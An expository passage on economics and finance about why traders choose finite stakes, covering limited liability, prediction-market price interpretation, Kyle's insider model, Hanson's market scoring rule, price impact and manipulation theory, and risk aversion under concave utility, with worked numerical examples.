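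An employee's contract can also change how much risk they take. *Do Managers with Limited Liability Take More Risky Decisions?* (2010) considers risk-neutral managers who must make an effort to gather information before they decide. Under limited liability, the employer does best by paying more for outcomes that good work makes relatively more likely, and the managers may then make less risky decisions than they would under full liability.

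Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann tested the effect experimentally in *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability*. Subjects saw an imperfect signal of whether an investment would succeed, stated how likely they thought success was, and decided how much to invest. Each subject did this under both full and limited liability. They invested more under limited liability, which also strongly affected their *motivated beliefs*, meaning beliefs people hold because they are convenient. The player in the coin example knows the odds and takes the bet anyway, but a real investor may also misjudge the odds because someone else will pay for the mistake.

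### A market of traders who spend everything

Budgets also affect prices in a market with many risk-neutral traders. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Observers often read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance of the event. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, asks whether this reading is justified if the traders are risk neutral, disagree about the probability, and have fixed budgets.

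He assumes that no trader is large enough to move the price and that budgets are unrelated to beliefs. The prices of a Yes contract and a No contract add up to $1. When Yes costs 70 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 71% chance expects to make a cent on each Yes contract, so she spends her whole budget on Yes. Someone who thinks the chance is 69% spends his whole budget on No.

Suppose there are 1,000 traders with $100 each. The market issues one Yes and one No contract for every dollar, so there are 100,000 of each. At 70 cents, it takes $70,000 to buy all the Yes contracts, which is the combined budget of 700 traders. So if the price is 0.70, exactly 70% of the traders must believe that the probability is above 0.70. Manski's general condition, for a price *p* and beliefs *q*, is:

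*p* = the share of traders for whom *q* > *p*

The price is therefore a *quantile* of the traders' beliefs, a value that a given share of those beliefs fall below. Here it is the 30th percentile, not the average. Manski notes that the economist Mukhtar Ali found the same condition in 1977 for bets on two-horse races.

We can infer much less about the average belief from a price of 0.70. The average is lowest if the 700 Yes buyers all believe the chance is barely above 0.70 and the other 300 think the event is impossible, which gives about 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.49. It is highest if the 700 are certain of the event and the other 300 put the chance just below 0.70, which gives about 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.91. The average could be anywhere between these figures. For a price *p*, it lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², a range that is widest when the price is 0.50 and narrow when it is near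 0 or 1.

In an earlier version of *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) applied this to a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power in Iraq by June 2003. Its price in early October 2002 was 0.75, so on Manski's assumptions the traders' average belief could have been anything from about 0.56 to 0.94.

If traders change their minds when they see the price, it makes no difference in Manski's model as long as nobody moves from one side of the price to the other, because even a slightly optimistic trader already spends their whole budget. If optimists have larger budgets than pessimists, the price equals the optimists' share of the money instead of their share of the traders, so a price of 0.70 means that optimists hold 70% of the money.

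### The replies to Manski

Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replace Manski's risk-neutral traders with risk-averse ones. If a trader has logarithmic utility and wealth *y*, the number of Yes contracts she wants is:

*y* × (*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

A negative number means that she sells Yes contracts, which is equivalent to buying No. With $100 and a price of 0.70, she spends about $3 on Yes if her belief is 0.71, $33 if it is 0.80 and $90 if it is 0.97. A risk-neutral trader would spend $100 in all three cases. The logarithmic trader's demand is proportional to the gap between her belief and the price, so supply and demand balance when the gaps, weighted by wealth, cancel out. The price then equals the wealth-weighted average belief, however beliefs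 are distributed. If wealth is unrelated to beliefs, the price is the average belief.

With other degrees of risk aversion, the price can differ from the average belief, but usually not by much. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's simulations, when beliefs are spread evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the price is typically within one percentage point of the average. The gap is larger for risk-neutral traders. If their beliefs are spread evenly from 0.4 to 1, for example, the average is 0.70, but Manski's condition gives a price of 0.625.

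Gjerstad also objects that Manski's extreme cases require implausible beliefs. For example, a price of 0.40 can occur with an average belief of 0.64 only if about two-fifths of the traders are virtually certain of the event and the rest put its chance just below 0.40. When beliefs cluster around a single peak, the price is much closer to the average belief.

The two sides seem to disagree about which prices are most informative. Manski's range is widest at 0.50, whereas Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that prices near 0.50 are especially accurate. The results differ because Manski allows any distribution of beliefs, while Wolfers and Zitzewitz's finding depends on beliefs being roughly symmetric, so that optimists and pessimists balance at 0.50 whatever their attitude to risk.

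Wolfers and Zitzewitz also look for evidence of how real traders behave. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls suggested that 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. If traders had the same beliefs as the public, these figures imply an average belief of 0.55 if traders had logarithmic utility, and between 0.57 and 0.59 if they were risk-neutral. The example does little to show which model fits real traders, because all the models give similar answers at a price so close to 0.50.

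A better test uses 1.4 million probability forecasts from an American football contest. Prices on a real-money market were slightly more extreme than the average forecast, whereas risk-neutral trading would have pulled them towards 0.50. The model that fitted best assumed traders considerably more risk averse than logarithmic utility implies. But the forecasters and the traders were not necessarily the same people, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz excluded the 40% or so of players who most often gave forecasts of 0 or 1. They say this made little difference, and they don't regard the exercise as a robust measure of risk aversion. The result is still evidence that the market was not full of people who spend their whole budget on any small edge.

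Manski had suggested that his assumptions might be a best case for reading prices as probabilities, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz call them a worst case. In the final version of his paper, Manski accepts the results about risk-averse traders and concludes that the price generally depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. His theorem remains correct for risk-neutral traders, but the replies give good reasons to think real traders are not risk neutral.

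### Limits on money and limits on units

How a limit affects prices also depends on whether it applies to money or to the number of contracts. Ottaviani and Sørensen imagine a market on a football final between Italy and Denmark, where risk-neutral traders have limited budgets and disagree about the teams' chances. When good news about Italy arrives, the price of an Italy contract rises, so Italy's supporters can afford fewer contracts. Denmark contracts become cheaper, so Denmark's supporters can buy more. For the market to balance, some traders who were betting on Denmark must switch to Italy, so the price of an Italy contract has to stay low enough for them to want it.

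Suppose the traders' initial beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the price starts at 0.50. They then learn something four times as likely to be true if Italy will win as if Denmark will. An observer who started at 0.50 should now give Italy an 80% chance. The price underreacts, rising only to about 0.67, even though every trader has updated correctly.

If the market instead capped the number of contracts each trader could buy, Italy's supporters could still buy their full allowance at the higher price. Over a wide range of news, nobody would have to change sides, so the underreaction would disappear. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that prices also underreact when traders have no budget limit but become less risk averse as they grow richer. Good news about Italy means its supporters' money buys less, which makes them in effect poorer and so more cautious.

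## When larger trades get worse prices

A bettor with unlimited money can still have a best stake if the odds get worse as she bets more. Suppose a bookmaker taking bets on the 60/40 coin pays winners 1 − *x*/600 dollars per dollar staked, where *x* is the bettor's whole stake. Her edge is then 0.6 × (1 − *x*/600) − 0.4, or 0.2 − 0.001*x* per dollar, and her expected gain is:

0.2*x* − 0.001*x*²

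Her expected gain peaks at $10, when she stakes $100. She still has an edge of 10 cents per dollar at that stake, but she stops because another dollar would worsen the odds on the first hundred. At $200 the bookmaker pays only 67 cents on the dollar and her edge is zero. Her utility is still linear in money, but her expected payoff is no longer linear in her stake.

In financial markets this effect is called *price impact*: buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down.

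### Kyle's insider

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) shows how price impact can arise even when everyone who sets prices is risk neutral. Its simplest model has a single auction for one asset and three kinds of participant. An *insider* knows the asset's eventual value, *v*. *Noise traders* buy or sell random amounts unrelated to *v*. *Market makers* compete to take the other side of all these orders. Before trading, everyone except the insider expects the asset to be worth *p*₀.

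The insider and the noise traders place their orders at the same time, so she doesn't know what the noise traders will do. If she orders *x* units and they order *u*, the market makers see only the total, *x* + *u*. They set one price for all the orders, equal to the value they expect given that total, so they break even on average. Kyle assumes that *v* and *u* follow normal distributions, and he finds an equilibrium in which the price is a linear function of the total:

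*p* = *p*₀ + *λ*(*x* + *u*)

Here *λ* is the amount by which each extra unit ordered raises the price. Since the noise traders' orders average zero, the insider expects to pay *p*₀ + *λx* per unit, and her expected profit is:

(*v* − *p*₀ − *λx*) × *x*

An extra unit adds *v* − *p*₀ − 2*λx* to her expected profit. Her best trade is (*v* − *p*₀)/(2*λ*), where that addition falls to zero, and it earns her (*v* − *p*₀)²/(4*λ*) on average.

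Suppose the asset is worth $10 more than the market makers expect and *λ* is 0.5. She should buy 10/(2 × 0.5) = 10 units. That raises the expected price by $5, so her expected profit is $5 per unit, or $50 in total.

| Units bought | Expected price rise | Expected profit per unit | Expected total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.50 | $7.50 | $37.50 |
| 10 | $5 | $5 | $50 |
| 15 | $7.50 | $2.50 | $37.50 |
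| 20 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| 30 | $15 | −$5 | −$150 |

Her actual profit depends on the noise traders. If they also buy 10 units, the price rises by the full $10 and she makes nothing. If they sell 10, the price doesn't move and she makes $100.

The market makers work out *λ* from how much they think the insider knows and how much noise there is. If *v* has standard deviation *σᵥ* and the noise traders' orders have standard deviation *σᵤ*, then in equilibrium *λ* = *σᵥ*/(2*σᵤ*). If *σᵥ* is $10 and *σᵤ* is 10 units, *λ* is 0.5, and the insider buys one unit for every dollar by which the asset is underpriced. Her orders then vary as much as the noise traders' do, so the market makers attribute half of any total to her and raise the price by 50 cents per unit.

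Her profit comes from the noise traders, who lose $50 on average in this example. Their trades also hide her order, so her best trade is smaller when they trade less. If they traded twice as much, *λ* would halve, and she would buy 20 units, move the price by the same amount and expect to make $100. If they traded a tenth as much, *λ* would be 5, and she would buy one unit and expect to make $5.

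### Hanson's automated market maker

The economist Robin Hanson designed a market maker for prediction markets that may have very few traders. It is a formula, the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, which always quotes a price and will always trade. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, set it out in terms of a cost function. Suppose traders hold *y* contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and *n* contracts that pay $1 if it doesn't. In total they have paid, apart from a constant:

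*C* = *b* ln(*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*))

A new trader pays the difference between *C* after her trade and *C* before it. The price of the next small fraction of a Yes contract is:

*e*^(*y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*))

Whoever runs the market chooses the number *b*. A larger *b* means that each purchase moves the price less.

Suppose *b* is 100, nobody has traded yet, and a risk-neutral trader thinks the event has a probability of 0.8. The price starts at 50 cents. She keeps buying Yes contracts as long as the next one costs less than the 80 cents she expects it to pay.

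1. After she buys *x* contracts, the price is *e*^(*x*/100) / (*e*^(*x*/100) + 1). This reaches 0.8 when *e*^(*x*/100) = 4, so she buys 100 ln 4, or about 139 contracts.
2. She pays 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2, which is about $92, or 66 cents per contract on average.
3. She expects the contracts to pay 0.8 × 138.6 = $110.90, so her expected profit is about $19.
4. If the event happens she makes $47. If it doesn't, she loses the whole $92.

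Buying either more or less would lower her expected profit:

| Contracts bought | Cost | Price afterwards | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $28.09 | 0.62 | $11.91 |
| 100 | $62.01 | 0.73 | $17.99 |
| 139 | $91.63 | 0.80 | $19.27 |
| 200 | $143.38 | 0.88 | $16.62 |
| 400 | $332.50 | 0.98 | −$12.50 |

If *b* were 200, all her figures except the prices would double. Her expected profit is *b* times a measure of how far her belief is from the starting price, here 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193. This is why the post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* describes *b* as the price the market's sponsor pays for information.

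In a market with two outcomes that starts at 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln 2, which is about $69 here. A trader who is certain of the event has no best trade size, because the price never quite reaches $1 and so every extra contract adds a little profit. But 500 contracts earn her $68.64, so she gives up less than a dollar by stopping there.

#### Why one trader stops halfway

Kyle's insider stops when the price has moved halfway to the true value, whereas Hanson's trader trades until the price matches her belief. They differ because Kyle's insider pays the same price for every unit, so buying an eleventh makes the first ten more expensive. Hanson's trader pays the current price for each contract, and later purchases don't change what she paid for earlier ones. If Kyle's insider could buy this way, with the price rising steadily by 50 cents per unit, she would buy 20 units instead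 of 10 and make $100 instead of $50.

#### Why the price moves at all

The scoring rule moves its price for a different reason than Kyle's market makers do. Chen and Pennock prove that it quotes the same prices as a risk-averse market maker that has negative exponential utility and trades so as to keep its expected utility constant. As this market maker sells more Yes contracts, it stands to lose more if the event happens, so it charges more for the next one.

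A market maker with linear utility that ignored what other people thought would have no reason to raise its price. If it believed the chance of Yes was 0.5, it would sell any number of Yes contracts at 50 cents. A risk-neutral trader who believed the chance was 0.8 would want to buy without limit, and nothing would cap the market maker's losses. Kyle's market makers are also risk neutral, but they raise the price because they treat a large buy order as evidence that the asset is worth more. So price impact requires a counterparty who either dislikes risk or learns from the order.

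### Trading until the edge is gone

Kyle's insider leaves half of her edge unused because she is the only person who has it. Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, give formulas for a market in which several insiders all know the true value. Each one takes account of her own effect on the price but ignores the harm she does to the others, as competing firms do when they choose how much to produce. If the asset is again underpriced by $10, and both standard deviations are still 10, their formulas imply:

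| Number of insiders | Units they buy in total | Expected price rise | Edge left per unit | Expected total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $5 | $5 | $50 |
| 4 | 20 | $8 | $2 | $40 |
| 100 | 100 | $9.90 | $0.10 | $9.90 |

With *N* insiders, the price moves *N*/(*N* + 1) of the way to the true value. As more insiders join, their edge and their total profit both shrink towards zero, even though together they hold more of the asset.

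In the usual equilibrium, risk-neutral traders with plenty of money and the same information trade until the price equals the expected value. At any other price, somebody would gain by trading more. Once the two are equal, every position is equally good to a risk-neutral trader. Traders with fixed budgets may run out of money before the price gets that far, and risk-averse traders stop sooner because they want to be paid for bearing risk.

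The argument also holds only if the traders agree on the probability of the event, or come to agree by watching the price. If one is sure that the probability is 0.6 and another is sure that it is 0.7, no price gives both an edge of zero.

Dridi and Germain find that total profit can also stay above zero, however many insiders there are, when each has only a noisy estimate of the value. By their formula, this happens only if the estimates get less precise as the number of insiders grows. If each estimate has the same fixed precision, total profit still falls to zero.

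#### Trading more than once

An insider who can trade repeatedly has a reason to trade slowly, since a large order today reveals information that she could use tomorrow. In the version of Kyle's model with many auctions, the price reflects a lone insider's information gradually, and fully by the end of trading. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) shows that when two or more insiders have the same information, each tries to trade before the others, so the price reflects most of that information very quickly, and immediately as the time between auctions shrinks to zero.

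Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, studies risk-neutral traders who each have only part of the relevant information, both in markets like Kyle's and in markets that use a scoring rule. For a broad class of securities, such as one whose value is the sum of the traders' separate pieces of information, the price in every equilibrium ends up at the value the traders would expect if they pooled everything they knew.

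The process can fail for other securities. Suppose one trader has seen the result of one fair coin, another has seen the result of a second, and a contract pays $1 if the two coins match. Together they know what it will pay, but each alone still thinks the chance of a match is one half. At a price of 50 cents, neither expects to profit from trading, so the price can stay there even though their combined information shows that it is wrong.

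### How much real prices move

In most real markets, price impact is nonlinear. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, measured it using eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records, which let them follow individual trading accounts. They treated a trader's run of orders in the same direction as one large trade. For small trades, the price moves in proportion to size. For larger ones, it moves roughly with the square root of size, so a trade four times as large moves the price about twice as far.

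In fits to 2,299 stock records, price impact grew as trade size raised to a power that averaged 0.489. A stock counted twice if it appeared in both halves of the data. Simulated data with a true exponent of one half gave the same average. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports the same pattern for Apple shares in the United States. According to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025), the pattern still has no agreed explanation.

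Square-root impact moves the price less than linear impact does for large trades, but it still gives a risk-neutral trader a best trade size. Suppose she has an edge of *μ* per share and her trade moves the price by *k*√*x*, which she pays on every share. Her expected profit is *μx* − *kx*^1.5, which peaks when the price has moved by two-thirds of her edge. Her best trade is therefore (2*μ*/3*k*)² shares, so doubling the edge quadruples the trade, whereas it only doubles the trade for Kyle's insider, with linear impact.

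With the average price impact that Sato and Kanazawa found, a trader who expects a 1% gain on a stock that typically moves 2% a day should buy a very large but finite amount, about 16% of a day's trading volume.

### Round trips that make money

All these traders stop buying because their own purchases raise the price. But a trader who can move the price might also profit from moving it, even if she knows nothing about what the asset is worth. She could push the price up by buying, then sell at the higher price.

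Huberman and Stanzl, in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, ask which price rules make this possible. A *round trip* is a series of trades that leaves the trader holding what she started with. They call a round trip a *price manipulation* if its expected profit is positive.

In Kyle's single-auction example, each unit moves the price by 50 cents, so an uninformed trader who buys 10 units pays $5 more than the starting price for each. If the same rule applies when she sells, the price falls back to where it started and she loses $5 per unit. Splitting the purchase or the sale into smaller orders reduces the loss but can't turn it into an expected gain.

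Suppose instead that each order permanently moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size, so an order for one share moves it by 1 cent and an order for four shares moves it by 2 cents. She buys 40 shares one at a time, which raises the price by 40 cents. Then she sells them in ten blocks of four, which lowers it by only 20 cents. She pays an average of 20.5 cents above the starting price and receives an average of 29 cents above it, for a profit of $3.40. If she does the same with 400 shares, she makes $394. She makes more with every extra round of trading, so she has no best plan.

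Huberman and Stanzl prove that a price rule that stays the same over time can rule out such schemes only if its permanent part is linear. If large orders move the price less than proportionally, the trader buys in small orders and sells in large ones. If they move it more than proportionally, she does the reverse. If purchases move the price more than sales of the same size, she can buy and then sell in equal blocks.

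#### Profit that outgrows risk

Even linear impact fails if the market becomes much easier to trade in at the right moment. In one of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, the price starts at $10. Each unit traded moves it by $1 in the first two periods and by nothing in the third. A trader buys *q* units in each of the first two periods, at expected prices of 10 + *q* and 10 + 2*q*, and sells all 2*q* in the third, at an expected price of 10 + 2*q*. Her expected profit is:

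2*q*(10 + 2*q*) − *q*(10 + *q*) − *q*(10 + 2*q*) = *q*²

News and other people's orders also move the price, so she may lose money. But the standard deviation of her profit grows only in proportion to *q*. If it is $10 for each unit of *q*, for example:

| *q* | Expected profit | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $100 | 1 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | 100 |

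The last column is the *Sharpe ratio*, the expected profit divided by its standard deviation. On the 60/40 coin it is about 0.2 at any stake, because doubling the stake doubles both the expected gain and the risk. On this round trip, the ratio and the expected profit both rise without limit as the trade grows. Huberman and Stanzl call this a *quasi-arbitrage*. A trader who judged bets by their Sharpe ratio would find all stakes on the coin equally good, but she would want to make this round trip as large as possible. Price impact usually restrains a risk-neutral trader, but here it gives even a more cautious trader a reason to trade without limit.

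Manipulation can also involve two assets that each look safe. In another of their examples, buying a share of A raises the price of A by $1 and of B by 50 cents, while buying a share of B raises only the price of B, by $1. Selling has the opposite effects. Trading one share at a time, a trader buys three shares of B and then eight of A, then sells the three of B and then the eight of A. She loses $8 on A but makes $9 on B. To prevent this, trades in A must affect the price of B exactly as much as trades in B affect the price of A.

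Huberman and Stanzl show that uninformed traders cannot profit in Kyle's model by pretending to be informed, because *λ* hardly changes from one auction to the next in equilibrium. The economist Fischer Black had suspected that such traders could.

#### Can anyone do this in practice?

The theorem applies only to the permanent part of price impact, so the square-root pattern in real prices does not necessarily allow manipulation. The measured movement may include a temporary part that soon fades. Huberman and Stanzl therefore think a non-linear estimate may result from a badly specified model, although it could also mean that traders have missed an opportunity.

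Later models try to reconcile the pattern with the absence of profitable round trips. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) looks for a price rule in which the lasting effect of a whole large trade is concave but no round trip is profitable on average. In *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026), the price responds linearly to the balance of buying and selling, and impact is concave because other traders' orders oppose the price movement. That model allows no round trip to make money on average, at least when costs are measured in logarithms of price.

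Temporary impact can also limit the size of a profitable manipulation. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies a risk-neutral trader who has 21 rounds to make a round trip. In its main example, permanent impact grows with the 0.1 power of order size, and the trader also pays a temporary cost per share proportional to the size of each order. Doubling every order multiplies the gain from moving the price by about 2.1 but multiplies the total temporary cost by 4. The trader can therefore profit from manipulation, but her profit is highest at a finite order size.

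They also trained a learning algorithm on simulated trades without telling it the price rule. The algorithm found profitable manipulations when prices were moderately volatile, but neither it nor a conventional statistical method could find any when prices were very volatile.

The best size in this example depends on the fixed number of rounds. In Huberman and Stanzl's setting, the trader can place more orders while keeping each one the same size. Her gain from moving the price grows with the square of the number of orders, while her temporary costs grow in proportion to that number. If she could add rounds indefinitely without changing the price rule, those costs would not limit how much she trades.

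## How concave utility sets a finite stake

A bettor with a concave utility function can have a best stake even if the odds never worsen and her credit never runs out. Each extra dollar staked on the 60/40 coin still adds 20 cents to her expected wealth. But each adds less to her expected utility than the one before, and eventually extra dollars reduce it.

### The first-order condition

Let *R* be the net payoff per unit of exposure, which for the coin is either $1 or −$1. An agent with wealth *w* who holds *x* units finishes with *w* + *xR*, so she chooses *x* to maximise:

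E[*u*(*w* + *xR*)]

Here E means the expected value. *Marginal utility*, written *u*′, is the utility that one more dollar adds, or the slope of the utility curve. A small increase in exposure changes her utility in each outcome in proportion to *u*′(*w* + *xR*) × *R*. At her best stake, these changes cancel out on average:

E[*u*′(*w* + *xR*)*R*] = 0

Economists call this the *first-order condition*. Border (2018), in *Investment and Risk Aversion*, derives it for an investor who divides her money between a safe asset and a risky one, where *R* is the risky asset's extra return. If her utility is concave, she can't improve on a stake that satisfies the condition. Border points out that a stake can satisfy it only if the bet can lose, because otherwise a larger stake would never make her worse off.

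For the coin, the condition is:

0.6 × *u*′(*w* + *x*) = 0.4 × *u*′(*w* − *x*)

A bettor with concave utility raises her stake until a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to her after a loss as after a win. A larger stake increases this ratio because it makes her richer if she wins and poorer if she loses, and an extra dollar matters more to her when she is poorer. For a risk-neutral bettor, the ratio is 1 at every stake, so she never has a reason to stop.

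Consider again the player with $25 whose utility is the square root of her wealth:

| Stake | Value of a dollar after a loss, relative to after a win | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.04 | $25.19 |
| $7 | 1.33 | $25.92 |
| $9.62 | 1.50 | $26.00 |
| $17.75 | 2.43 | $25.00 |
| $24 | 7.00 | $21.16 |

Her best stake is $9.62, and betting it is as good for her as a certain gain of $1. At a stake of $17.75 she is indifferent between betting and not betting, and above that she would rather not bet.

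In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue that the shape of a utility curve reflects both the marginal utility of money and an attitude towards pure risk. The first-order condition holds whether or not they are right.

### The Arrow–Pratt measure

The statistician John Pratt proposed a measure of risk aversion in 1964, in a paper reprinted as Pratt (1992), *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*. The economist Kenneth Arrow arrived at the same measure independently. The *Arrow–Pratt measure* is:

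*r*(*w*) = −*u*″(*w*) / *u*′(*w*)

The second derivative, *u*″, is the rate at which marginal utility changes as wealth rises. Dividing by *u*′ makes it a proportional rate, so *r* doesn't depend on the arbitrary unit in which we measure utility. For square-root utility, *r* is 1/(2*w*). At $25, *r* is 0.02, so each extra dollar is worth about 2% less than the one before. Logarithmic utility is twice as risk averse at any wealth, with *r* = 1/*w*.

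The measure also gives an estimate of the risk premium for a small bet, roughly ½ × *r* × the variance of the payoff (the square of its standard deviation). A $1 stake on the coin has a variance of 0.96, so the square-root player's premium is about 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.96, or one cent. At a $7 stake, the estimate is 47 cents and the true premium is 48 cents. At $24, the estimate is $5.53, well below the true $8.64, because her risk aversion changes a lot between a wealth of $1 and a wealth of $49.

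In *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970) therefore treat *r* as a measure of local risk aversion. They add a second concept, *size-of-risk aversion*, to describe people who will pay a higher percentage above the fair price to insure against larger risks.

For an even-money coin, if we add up *r* over every level of wealth from *w* − *x* to *w* + *x*, we get the logarithm of the ratio in the table above. The best stake is the *x* at which this total reaches ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Someone who is more risk averse at every level of wealth reaches that total at a smaller stake. Border proves that the more risk-averse person stakes less on any bet, by writing that person's utility as a concave function of the other person's.

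If *r* falls as wealth rises, a richer bettor needs a wider range of outcomes to reach the same total, so she stakes more. The square-root player, for example, always stakes about 38% of her wealth. Hildreth and Tesfatsion (1974), in *A Model of Choice with Uncertain Initial Prospect*, say that economists generally regard falling risk aversion as typical. They prove that it makes the best stake rise with wealth even if the agent's other wealth is uncertain, provided the bet has a positive edge and is independent of that wealth. Quadratic utility, popular because it makes the algebra easy, implies instead that people put less money into risky assets as they get richer, which is a good reason to distrust it.

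### The coin under exponential utility

The calculation is simplest when risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth. The utility function is then *exponential*:

*u*(*w*) = −*e*^(−*aw*)

Its Arrow–Pratt measure is the constant *a*. For the coin, the first-order condition becomes:

1. 0.6 × *e*^(−*a*(*w* + *x*)) = 0.4 × *e*^(−*a*(*w* − *x*))
2. Dividing both sides by 0.4 × *e*^(−*a*(*w* + *x*)) gives *e*^(2*ax*) = 1.5.
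3. So the best stake is *x* = ln(1.5)/(2*a*), or about 0.203/*a*.

| Risk aversion, *a* | Best stake | Expected gain | Certainty equivalent of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2.03 | $0.41 | $0.20 |
| 0.01 | $20.27 | $4.05 | $2.04 |
| 0.001 | $202.73 | $40.55 | $20.41 |
| 0.0001 | $2,027.33 | $405.47 | $204.11 |

Dividing *a* by ten multiplies the bettor's best stake by ten. As *a* approaches zero, she becomes almost risk neutral and her best stake grows without limit, but it is finite for any positive *a*.

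At her best stake, the risk premium equals about half of the expected gain. If she stakes exactly twice as much, it equals the whole gain. With *a* = 0.01, for example, any stake below $40.55 is better than not betting, and any stake above it is worse. Hildreth and Tesfatsion prove that any strictly concave utility function with a best stake has such a cut-off.

Wealth cancels out in step 2, so a bettor with exponential utility stakes the same amount whether she is rich or poor. If *a* is 0.001 and she has only $25, she wants to borrow another $178. Exponential utility has no special point at zero wealth, so she treats debt as just another level of wealth.

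### Normally distributed returns

Many financial models assume that an asset's payoff follows a normal distribution. Suppose the payoff per unit has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. With exponential utility, the certainty equivalent of an uncertain gain *X* is:

−(1/*a*) × ln E[*e*^(−*aX*)]

Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, use the same formula with the opposite sign as a measure of risk, under the name *entropic risk measure*. If *X* comes from holding *x* units of the asset, the formula simplifies to:

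*μx* − ½*aσ*²*x*²

The first term is the expected gain, which grows in proportion to the holding. The second is the risk premium, which grows with its square. A bookmaker who worsens his odds as the stake grows produces an objective of the same form, so risk aversion acts like a private price impact that only the agent feels. Her certainty equivalent peaks at:

*x* = *μ*/(*aσ*²)

Suppose a share has an expected gain of $2 and a standard deviation of $20, and *a* is 0.0001. The agent buys 2/(0.0001 × 400) = 50 shares. Her expected gain is $100, but because of the risk, she values the position the same as a certain $50. Doubling the expected gain would double her holding, while doubling the standard deviation would cut it to a quarter. A risk-neutral trader with a position limit would keep the same holding after either change.

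The formula is also a good approximation for the coin. With *a* = 0.01 it gives 0.2/(0.01 × 0.96) = $20.83, compared with the exact $20.27.

With several assets, the size of each stake also depends on the correlations between them. Suppose a second share has the same mean and standard deviation as the first. If the two are uncorrelated, the agent buys 50 of each. If their correlation is 0.5, she buys only 33 of each, because they tend to lose together. If it is −0.5, she buys 100 of each. As the correlation approaches −1, the losses on one share almost exactly offset the gains on the other, so little risk remains to restrain her, and her holdings grow without limit.

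An agent with exponential utility who faces normal returns holds risky assets in the proportions that give the highest Sharpe ratio, and her risk aversion determines only how much she invests in total. Whelan (2026), in *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets*, notes that derivations of this rule usually assume either normal returns or quadratic utility. He reaches the same proportions without either assumption by approximating a general concave utility function using its first and second derivatives.

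### Why a risk-averse agent takes some of every good bet

Risk aversion limits the stake, but it doesn't by itself justify refusing a favourable bet altogether. Arrow showed that an expected utility maximiser with a smooth utility function will stake at least a little on any bet with a positive edge.

The proof follows from the first-order condition. The slope of expected utility with respect to the stake is E[*u*′(*w* + *xR*)*R*]. When *x* is zero, wealth is *w* in every outcome, so *u*′ takes the same value throughout and the slope is:

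*u*′(*w*) × E[*R*] = *u*′(*w*) × *μ*

If the agent prefers more money to less and the expected gain per unit staked, *μ*, is positive, expected utility slopes upward at a zero stake, so a small enough stake is better than none. This is because, for small stakes, expected wealth rises in proportion to the stake, while the risk premium grows with the square of the stake.

If *μ* is zero, a risk-averse agent doesn't bet. If *μ* is negative, she takes the other side if she can do so at the same odds. So two risk-averse people who disagree enough about a coin can always find a bet that suits them both. Suppose Ann thinks heads has a 60% chance, Ben thinks tails has a 55% chance, and both have exponential utility with *a* = 0.01. At even money, Ann likes any stake on heads below $40.55 and Ben likes any stake on tails below $20.07, so both would welcome a $10 bet. Hildreth and Tesfatsion prove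 a general version of this result.

Bernoulli noticed that expected value is a good guide for small stakes. The economist Matthew Rabin later argued against using concave utility to explain everyday caution, because someone with concave utility would be nearly risk-neutral when the stakes are small.

The proof assumes that the agent's other wealth doesn't depend on the bet. Suppose Ann already stands to win $60 from someone else if the coin lands heads. A bet on heads would then pay her when she is already richer. Her best stake on heads falls from $20.27 to −$9.73, which means she bets $9.73 on tails even though heads is the favourable side. If instead she stands to lose $60 on heads, she stakes $50.27 on heads, because the bet now pays out when she has lost money elsewhere. Hildreth and Tesfatsion say that such a bet has "insurance value". A risk-averse agent may therefore stake money even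 on a bet with a zero or slightly negative edge.

### When concavity is not enough

Some concave utility functions do not produce a finite stake. The simplest example is linear utility, which is weakly concave, but a function that weights losses more heavily than gains can also fail to produce one.

Suppose a bettor values a gain of $1 at 1 and a loss of $1 at −*k*, where *k* is greater than 1. Her utility curve consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink at her current wealth. A stake of *x* dollars on the 60/40 coin is worth:

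0.6*x* − 0.4*kx* = (0.6 − 0.4*k*) × *x*

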